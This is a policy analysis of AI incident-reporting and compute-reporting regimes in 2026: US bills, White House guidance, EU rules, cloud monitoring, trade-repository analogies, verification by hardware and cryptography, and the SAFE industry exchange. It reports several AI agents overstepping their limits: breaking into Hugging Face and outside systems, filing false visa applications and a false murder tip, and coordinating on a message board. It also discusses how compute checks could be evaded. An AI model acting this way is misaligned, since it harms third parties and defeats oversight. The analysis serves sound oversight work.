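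The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have pre-empted state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, has written a bill that would require incident reports to go to a state office within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would probably void that requirement.

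Fiefia still argues that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its ban on state rules has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to the Act.

At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national standard. He warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. These arguments apply better to AI law in general than to incident reports from frontier developers, because the companies concerned are mostly very large and the three state laws already share a definition of a critical safety incident. A single federal report would save a developer from filing with four offices across the three states, since Illinois requires two copies.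 It wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of people who read the report, because many attorneys general might opt in.

### The bills after the midterm elections

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan's *US HB9925*, 2026). In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her version would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

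Under Trahan's new approach, someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. The test would be especially awkward for rules about custody. A court could reasonably call either New York's or California's rule more protective, because New York's office can share reports more freely, which gives more officials a chance to act on a danger but gives a developer's secrets less protection.

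Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, with the Democrat Ted Lieu, on 23 July. It would require companies to report incidents within 15 days to a different custodian, the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends.

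If Congress hasn't passed these bills by early January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto a new version, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Moran will have some influence over what comes next as a co-chair of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to look into the causes of AI incidents. Members might then hear about incidents informally, without the bills' rules applying.

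### The White House channel

The White House's first plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *Scoop* reported in September that officials had shown companies the final framework at a meeting in early August and had not let them photograph it.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, changed course on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer describes these steps and the next day's guidance from CISA, the National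 Security Agency (NSA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce.

The guidance is voluntary. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so what OpenAI's team saw in late May would probably qualify. The visa applications also seem to qualify. The invented password theft would not, because an attacker's hidden instructions caused it, although Michael's process may cover cases like that.

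The guidance also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It advises companies to keep logs that are hard to alter, preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Companies that followed this advice would produce much better evidence than the FRONTIER Act's short report provides, including evidence that could be used against them.

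The White House has decided much less about who will keep the reports. The guidance sets up ways to share information with NIST, the NSA and CISA, while Michael works at the Pentagon, so a single report could end up with several offices in three departments. In early November, Hoefer described a system that officials were still building, but didn't identify one office that would keep the reports or explain who else could read them. The choice of office matters because the NSA, for example, both protects government systems and spies on foreign ones. A developer might hesitate to send it details of an unrepaired weakness that would be useful for either job.

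No law written for AI incidents limits what federal agencies may do with reports that companies send through these channels. CISA's 2002 programme could protect a report about critical infrastructure if the company submitted it voluntarily and in the right form. A developer that sent the same report to NIST would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. Reports that stayed with the task force might be out of the public's reach altogether, because the Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. Until Michael's process settles these questions, the legal protection for a report that a developer discloses immediately, as the order requires, may depend on which office the developer tells first.

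## Compute usage reports and the trade repository model

Developers that report AI incidents to the US government can't yet be sure how the law will protect their reports. The legal protection for compute reports was clearer in 2024, when the Department of Commerce collected information about large training runs under a law that makes leaking it a crime. Compute reports are also easier to share safely than incident reports, because a custodian can round a figure, delay its release or add it to other figures. How much of this the custodian needs to do depends on what a rival could learn from the exact figure.

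### What one figure reveals

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. On average the chips achieve 40% of that, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The total is:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

A rule of thumb estimates this total for a dense model, which uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text. The rule is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

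A reader who knows that the model has 10^12 parameters can therefore divide 1.6 × 10^26 by 6 × 10^12 and conclude that the developer trained it on about 27 trillion tokens. The developer may have run many expensive experiments to find out how much text a model of this size needs, and a rival who read the report would learn the answer without running them.

A rival that knows the hardware can also calculate how efficiently the developer used it. At full speed, the 50,000 chips would have performed 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the developer used 40% of their capacity. That percentage strongly affects the cost of training.

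The inferences are rougher for many real models. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N must count only that fraction. D counts a text twice if the developer trained on it twice. The rule also fails for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating attempts for the developer to score.

Even the total depends on how a chip's top speed is defined. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a developer needs about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. That is almost the same amount of useful chip time as in the example, but the total is over a third lower because the paper's figures imply a lower top speed per chip. The same chip can have several official top speeds, depending on how precisely it stores numbers, so a reporting rule has to specify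 which one to use.

A custodian can publish the example's figure in several forms:

| What the custodian publishes | Training data, if the reader knows the parameter count | How busy the chips were, if the reader knows the hardware and the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^26 | About 26 trillion tokens | About 40% |
| 2 × 10^26, rounded to one digit | 25 to 42 trillion tokens | 39% to 64% |
| Between 10^26 and 10^27 | 17 to 167 trillion tokens | At least 26% |
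| More than 10^26 | At least 17 trillion tokens | At least 26% |

Rounding to one digit hides little here because the true figure is near the bottom of its range. Wide bands hide more and still show whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold.

Delaying the public notice protects the developer's release schedule. The training run in the example would pass 10^26 operations on its 58th day, so rivals would learn from an immediate notice that a large model was probably a few months from release. A notice published a year later would not give away the schedule, though rivals might still find the data estimate useful. In either case, the regulator can have the exact figure immediately.

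### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required reports of this kind. President Biden's order on AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Department of Commerce to collect them. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

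The initial thresholds were 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The 50,000 chips in the example reach only half the cluster threshold, so the developer would have had to report the model, but nobody would have had to report the cluster. Heim and colleagues noted that the order would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models.

The Commerce Department started with a compulsory survey in January 2024. In a September notice in the Federal Register, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent requirement for companies to report every quarter on what they had done in the past three months and what they planned for the next six. A company that no longer met the criteria would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models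 and Computing Clusters* explains that the bureau would then send follow-up questions.

The plans would have been the most sensitive part, because a rival that learns about an upcoming training run can change its own launch date or try to buy the same chips first. Learning about a finished run lets it copy some of the methods. The cluster locations would have interested spies and saboteurs more than rivals.

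The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. The bureau argued that the armed forces would depend on these models, so officials needed to know who was building them and whether the models were reliable and secure. National defence is a somewhat awkward basis for a rule about AI safety, but it let the bureau use the Act's confidentiality clause.

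The clause, available on govinfo, the government's online library of official documents, applies to information that the president considers confidential or that the company asks to have treated as confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose it unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

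The bureau would have held the reports, and the public would normally not have seen them. The clause doesn't specify whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure, so it is unclear who else in government could have read them. It also doesn't limit how officials could use the reports. An official could apparently check a company's figures against its other legal duties and act on any discrepancy, as long as the figures stayed secret.

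President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the proposal, which removed the instruction the proposal was based on. A later government could try again under the same Act, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The bureau would then have to check whether the power to collect the reports was still in force.

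Trump's 2026 order instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers share the models themselves with the government before selling them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber operations determine which ones the scheme covers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. These tests are a better guide to danger than a count of computing operations, but officials can test a model only once it exists, whereas they can learn from a compute plan months earlier that one is coming.

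### What developers must report now

The EU has the main compute reporting duty still in force. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. The example's training run would pass 10^25 operations on its sixth day. A run on 50,000 chips has to be planned in advance, so the developer would know well beforehand that it would pass the threshold, and the Commission should receive the notice around the time the run starts.

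The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the amount of computing. Otherwise the model goes on a public list, which the Commission must keep without revealing trade secrets. Readers can guess that a listed model is above the threshold, but they don't learn by how much.

Developers must also document how much compute they used, how long training took, how many parameters the model has and what data they trained it on. They keep this file themselves and give it to the AI Office on request, and the duty of secrecy in Article 78 then applies. An official with all these figures can use the 6ND rule to check whether they are consistent. A documentation form accompanying the Code of Practice marks which items are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. Developers give some figures on the form only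 as ranges.

The check can't be very strict. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may estimate the total from its hardware, as in the example, or from the size of the model and its data, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%. With an estimate of 1.6 × 10^26, the true total could be anywhere between about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^26. This matters little for a model far above the threshold, but it could decide whether a smaller one counts as systemic.

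The laws of California, New York and Illinois use compute only to decide which developers they cover. None requires developers to report regularly how much compute they use. New York will register developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to register federally, but both depend on companies to recognise that they have crossed 10^26 operations and come forward.

That weakens incident reporting too, because a state office that receives no reports can't tell whether any company owed it one. If companies filed confidential notices giving their compute use as a wide range, the office would at least know which companies the law covers, and it would learn very little else.

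### What cloud providers can see

Someone has to check the compute figures that developers report. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Heim and colleagues propose that these providers keep records of large customers, verify their identities, and check what those customers tell the government. Airlines and banks already do similar identity checks on their customers.

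Cloud providers could do much of this with information they already have:

| Information | Do providers usually collect it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Roughly what kind of work it was |
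| How busy each chip was | Some do | A closer estimate of the computing |
| The customer's code, data and model | No | What exactly the customer was building |

In the example, the provider could tell from the bill alone that the customer ran at most 3.9 × 10^26 operations, but not whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones, or spent the 90 days answering users' questions.

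The provider can tell these apart by their patterns of chip use and network traffic. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise different kinds of AI model from such data with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would be more varied. An error rate of 5% might also be too high when each error could mean a false report to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking this against the patterns, and following up doubtful cases.

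A customer could avoid detection by splitting its work between providers. If the developer in the example divided its training run equally between three, each would see about 5 × 10^25 operations, well below 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total number of operations. They also want common reporting standards, so that someone can combine the reports from different providers.

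Identifying customers is difficult because they can fake names, addresses and much of the other information that providers collect. Banks investigate risky customers more thoroughly, for instance by finding out who ultimately owns a company. Cloud providers could realistically do the same for customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, because there are few of them.

The Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule in January 2024. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that it would have required American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The reports would have included each customer's name, address, source of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those with no interest in AI. The rule would not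 have covered domestic companies, even those training dangerous models.

Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see general usage figures on request, while the provider keeps the details unless an investigation or court case requires them. A break-in at the regulator, like the one at CISA, would then expose less data, but officials would see only what they thought to ask for.

Some providers, such as Google and Amazon, also compete with their customers by building AI models. They already know what their customers rent, so a duty to keep records gives them little new information to misuse. The risk could be much greater if providers had to ask customers what they are training and why.

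When a company such as Google or Meta trains models in its own data centres, there is no separate provider to check its claims. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, but then one department would be confirming the claims of another in the same company.

### Constitutional objections

In a law journal article, Lu examines whether American courts would allow such monitoring. That depends mostly on whether providers report numbers or look inside customers' files.

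The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company for its ordinary business. Lu thinks courts would treat cloud bills and usage logs the same way. Encrypted training data is different, because the customer has hidden it even from the provider. Newer decisions on mobile phones also suggest that the justices want stronger protection for large collections of digital information. But there is no consensus on encrypted files in the cloud, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone doesn't create a right to privacy.

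A private company that searches its own systems for its own reasons isn't bound by the Fourth Amendment, but it may be if it acts for the government. Several appeals courts have allowed internet companies to search voluntarily for images of child abuse, even though the law requires them to report what they find. For the same reason, the law could probably require providers to report large training runs they already know about, but requiring them to search every customer's files for dangerous models would be much riskier legally.

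The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. Courts allow compulsory disclosure of business information if it is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, and a count of operations almost certainly qualifies. The 2024 proposal also asked providers to identify models that could help with malicious cyber activity. That requires a judgement, perhaps a debatable one, so a court might apply a stricter test.

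Lu's most ambitious argument is that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. The same question arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled it. Courts do treat some computer code as speech, but critics may reply that code that only unlocks a file is more like a key than an opinion.

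These objections are not very serious for ordinary compute reports. They mostly prevent lawmakers from fixing the reports' main defect by demanding more information. Lu accepts that the information easiest to collect lawfully may be less useful to regulators, since a compute total doesn't show what a model can do.

### How trade repositories work

Financial regulators already have a system for continuously collecting confidential figures from competing companies. It covers derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks agreed most of these contracts privately, and when Lehman Brothers collapsed, regulators couldn't see who owed what to whom. In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that companies should report the contracts to central databases called trade repositories.

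Most trade repositories are private businesses. One of the largest belongs to the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, a company owned by financial firms, much as utilities control INPO. Unlike INPO, repositories work under close legal supervision. In the United States they register with derivatives regulators, and in the EU the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises them and can fine them.

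Regulators have direct electronic access to the data they need for their work, so they don't have to ask the banks for it. EU law bars a repository from using the data commercially unless the parties to the contract consent. The law doesn't stop regulators from using the data against the companies that reported it, because catching market abuse is one purpose of the system. Banks still report their contracts because the law requires them to and the other party to each contract has a record of it.

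The public sees much less. EU repositories publish totals for each class of derivative. American repositories publish individual deals without the parties' names, often soon after the deal. Because a very large deal could identify the bank behind it, the rules delay its publication and replace its exact size with a cap. The same tools would protect the compute figure in the example.

The early data was poor. Banks described the same kind of contract in different ways, left fields blank, and used different names for the same company. In March 2013, Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the American derivatives regulator, said the agency couldn't find the "London Whale" in its data. The Whale was a JPMorgan Chase trader whose enormous bets had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before.

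Regulators responded with standards. Every company now has a 20-character identifier, every contract has its own code, and repositories reject reports that fail basic checks. The EU generally requires a report for each side of a contract, so repositories can compare the two versions and look into differences. Even so, the EU rewrote its reporting format in 2024, ten years after reporting began, increasing the number of fields from 129 to 203.

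Direct access also failed at times. In 2016, ESMA fined the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation's European repository €64,000 because regulators' wait for data had grown from two days to 62 during 2014.

Access across borders was a legal problem as well as a technical one. The 2010 American law required foreign regulators to promise to cover a repository's legal costs before they could see its data. Many couldn't legally do so, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2015. Secrecy laws in some countries also prevented banks from naming the other party to a deal, so some reports lacked the most important detail.

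### A repository for compute

A compute repository could match reports as trade repositories do. The developer would report each large training run, the cloud provider would report the chips it supplied, and the repository would compare the two. In the example, the developer's 1.6 × 10^26 operations are well below the provider's upper limit of 3.9 × 10^26. But if the provider's records showed the chips working at 60% of their capacity, or about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, the repository would ask why the developer had reported about a third less. If every provider used the same identifier for a given customer, the repository would also detect a training run split between three providers.

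The method fails for developers with their own data centres, because there is no second party. Two banks on opposite sides of a deal both want the record to be correct, but no outsider has the same interest in the record of Google's training runs. The repository could compare the report with electricity bills or chip purchases, but this would only be a rough check.

Totals would also be harder to publish safely than in finance, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose three of them report a combined 4.1 × 10^26 operations in one quarter. The developer in the example can subtract its own 1.6 × 10^26 and learn that the other two used 2.5 × 10^26 together. If it also knows that one of them was between training runs, it knows the other's figure almost exactly. A compute repository would probably have to publish yearly totals, or bands, or nothing in a year with few reports.

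The case for a private custodian is also weaker than in finance. Trade repositories receive billions of reports, and regulators were glad to let the industry build and pay for the computers. A regulator could keep a list of the world's largest training runs by itself, in a spreadsheet. The case for a private custodian might be stronger if governments wanted hourly records from every large cluster.

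Experience with financial trade repositories suggests agreeing on definitions before collecting any reports, whoever keeps the list. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, and which top speed to assume for each chip. Otherwise, two honest companies could report the same work with figures that differ by a third or more.

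Governments should also decide early on foreign access to the reports, because developers rent chips in many countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses an international version of compute reporting, in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud providers would confirm that the developer had given notice before supplying the chips. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. In discussing chip location checks, it also warns that developers could rent data centres in countries outside the system.

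### Proving a figure without handing over the records

A custodian can't leak what it never receives. Cryptography offers a way for a developer to fix its records now and show them later, if at all:

1. Every hour, the developer writes down how much computing it used and adds a long random number to the entry.
2. It runs each entry through a hash function, which turns the entry into a short fingerprint, and sends only the fingerprints to the custodian.
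3. Months later, an inspector picks some of the hours, and the developer hands over those entries.
4. The inspector calculates their fingerprints again and compares them with the custodian's copies.

If the developer has changed an entry, the fingerprint will almost certainly differ. The random number stops the custodian from discovering a figure by calculating the fingerprint of every plausible one and looking for a match.

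A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting the developer prove, for example, that all the hidden entries add up to less than 10^26 without showing any of them. Such proofs are practical today for simple sums but not for everything a model does, because proving that slows the model down by several orders of magnitude (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

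None of this shows that the entries were true when the developer wrote them. A developer could commit to false figures and prove that they add up correctly. The records have to come from something that the developer can't easily manipulate, and one candidate is the hardware.

Many modern chips can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The chip records which program it loaded and signs that record with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that the approved program is running, without seeing the customer's data. If the approved program counts operations, the developer could send the custodian a signed total. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this kind of technology to show users that their messages to an AI model stay private, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it.

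Gloria Z is enthusiastic about the approach but lists several unsolved weaknesses. Its designers mainly wanted to keep out dishonest software, but a developer that wants to cheat may own the building and have physical access to the chips. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas. The signed record may leave out a setting that changes what the program does. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders have to trust the manufacturer, which controls the keys and keeps most of the design secret.

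A signature also covers only the program that produced it. The same machine could run a second, undeclared program, so the inspector needs to account for all of a data centre's capacity. Gloria Z gives a rough example of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. An operator that hides 1% of the chips' work can reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

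How much this matters depends on the threshold. The same hidden 1% would take about three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than 30 years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. A domestic reporting system can therefore be adequate despite small gaps that would ruin a treaty between rival powers, and it doesn't have to wait for perfect chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine verification between countries, which is harder. They suggest adding devices outside the chips, such as power meters and equipment that inspects traffic between machines. These would be easier to fit to existing data centres. A power meter can't reveal what the chips are calculating, but it can show that they did more work than the developer declared. Baker and colleagues believe that several such methods could eventually support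 each other, but a determined government could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

Experts disagree about how long that would take. For checks built into hardware, the estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected range from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never.

Baker and colleagues also list methods that need no new technology, including staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal those people are to their employer. To hide a training run on 50,000 chips, a company would need silence from the engineers who ran it, the staff who maintained the machines and whoever approved the electricity bill.

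## Industry exchanges and proposals for an independent AI incident body

A compute repository is still only an idea, but six large AI companies already exchange some safety findings confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum. In August 2026, a much larger group of technology companies drafted a second system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for incidents involving AI agents. Other proposals rely more on governments. The research organisation GovAI wants stronger reporting laws, about 400 scientists want a new international body, and Singapore has suggested a small pilot between countries. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving different recipients different versions of a report.

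| | Who holds the reports? | Who may read them? | Who investigates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Each company |
| SAFE (draft) | The exchange | The exchange's analysts | The company, with analysis by the exchange |
| GovAI | Presumably the existing authorities | The authorities, with lessons for other developers | Independent investigators |
| Kolt and colleagues | Mainly governments | Governments, with less detail for developers and experts | Mainly governments |
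| Scientists' letter | A new international body | Eventually everyone | Not settled |
| Singapore's pilot | Not settled | Participating countries | Not settled |

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in the pilot. The Frontier Model Forum limits what they share to three categories:

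- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules) or a way to corrupt training data
- threats from people who want to steal or manipulate a model, including their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping with biological weapons or acting autonomously

The agreement permits nine uses of this information, including detecting attacks, testing recipients' own models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and repairing weaknesses in recipients' own systems. Another is developing models more safely, for instance by generating artificial training data that closes a known safety gap. That use is probably the hardest to police, because a model that resists manipulation is also easier to sell, and a company can't see what its rivals do with the information it shares.

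The Forum wrote in May 2026 that the first year's sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gave no figures or examples. Outsiders can check who joined and what the rules are, but not how often the companies share information or what they changed as a result. Even a yearly count of how often information was shared in each category would help.

The events of 2026 suggest that the exchange is limited, because a voluntary exchange can pass on only what someone at a company has recognised as important. The exchange was more than a year old when an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. That observation would probably have counted as a capability of concern and given Anthropic a good reason to search its own test records. Anthropic began its search in July, after OpenAI's public announcement. Nobody outside the Forum knows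 whether OpenAI shared the May observation, but it seems unlikely that it did, because the OpenAI staff who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law makes competitors nervous about exchanging information, because they could use such exchanges to fix prices or hold back products. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes company lawyers who hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask either agency about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

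For example, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. Outsiders can learn more about the exchange from his testimony than from the Forum's claim of success, because the testimony is specific and Meserole had little reason to exaggerate the exchange's weakness, except perhaps to win a change in the law.

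On 23 July, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would protect companies from antitrust liability when they share information about six kinds of security risk. These include theft of a model by China or certain other countries, help with dangerous weapons, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee a model or switch it off. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first. Smaller developers would get the same protection as the Forum's members, who include no startups.

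Large companies could use safety as an excuse to agree on when to release products. To guard against this, the bill would make a company prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop the conduct. Just Security's contributors, who helped to shape the bill, think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof should deter abuse, but it could also deter honest companies whose lawyers are already cautious.

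The bill would address only one of the legal risks of speaking openly about incidents. In the hypothetical case of the stolen passwords, the company could tell its rivals about the postponed repair without risking antitrust liability, but its customers could still sue over the theft.

### What SAFE would require

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the SAFE draft on 4 August. The foundation runs the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia announced a few days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the main contributors came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Hugging Face had been the victim of the breach, and CrowdStrike had been assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

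Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the incidents that members would have to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses. The company's intentions would not matter, so a developer would have to report even if it believed its agent was attacking a simulation. This rule is sensible given the events of summer 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

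The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Reports on the progress of repairs |

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to already know an incident's cause. SAFE's timetable mostly avoids this problem because the first report can be incomplete and members have a month to prepare a public one.

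The public report makes SAFE more open than the state laws, which don't require a developer to publish an account of an incident. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, members may withhold it because of "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company's lawyers could describe nearly any embarrassing fact as a legal constraint. Accascina's rule in CircleID, that a company may correct a report but not veto it, would help if someone outside the company decided which constraints were genuine.

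### The 2026 incidents under SAFE

If OpenAI had been a member in July, SAFE would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on Monday 20 July, so its confidential report would have been due that Friday and its preliminary public report by 19 August. OpenAI announced the incident before 19 August and published its technical report a week after that date. SAFE would therefore have done little to speed up disclosure, though it might have given other companies' security staff an earlier analysis.

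SAFE's rules might have made more difference in the Medicare portal case, since OpenAI took about a month to notify the Australian government. "As soon as possible" suggests a shorter delay, but it is a weak standard because OpenAI could have argued that it had to finish investigating first.

It is less clear whether the draft covers the false murder tip and the visa applications. Anthropic's models sent them through web forms, and a developer could argue that filling in a public form is not unauthorised access. Yet both took up officials' time, and the tip could have sent police after an innocent person. The draft would need a wider definition to cover harm that agents cause through channels open to everyone.

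SAFE would also require members to preserve evidence, including prompts and records of the agent's actions, tool use, and permissions. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, could serve as a flight recorder. This looks practical, since NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a system at Uber that reconstructs what agents did, from prompt to outcome, in more than 200,000 sessions a day.

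A harness can show what an agent did but not why training made it behave that way. Aviation also has public investigators who can take the recorder after a crash, whereas SAFE would depend on each member to hand over its own records.

### The developers that stayed out

The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, but on 9 October the alliance's website still did not list Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). All four had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations.

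When asked about this, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, pointed to the hundreds of companies waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. That doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't a member. A better defence is that many members use agents that other companies developed, so Visa or Capital One could report that an OpenAI model had misbehaved even if OpenAI said nothing. But these companies can't see the tests that caused most of the summer's trouble.

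Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed setting up their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, which relays a report by The Information, says the body could start work by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards and might test models itself. It is unclear whether it would receive incident reports.

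Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a standards body in July, citing as an example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. That authority is private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and brokers generally have to join. The three developers want their body to be independent of government. Without a law behind it, their body would have less power over members that broke its rules than the stockbrokers' authority has.

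### Would SAFE be neutral?
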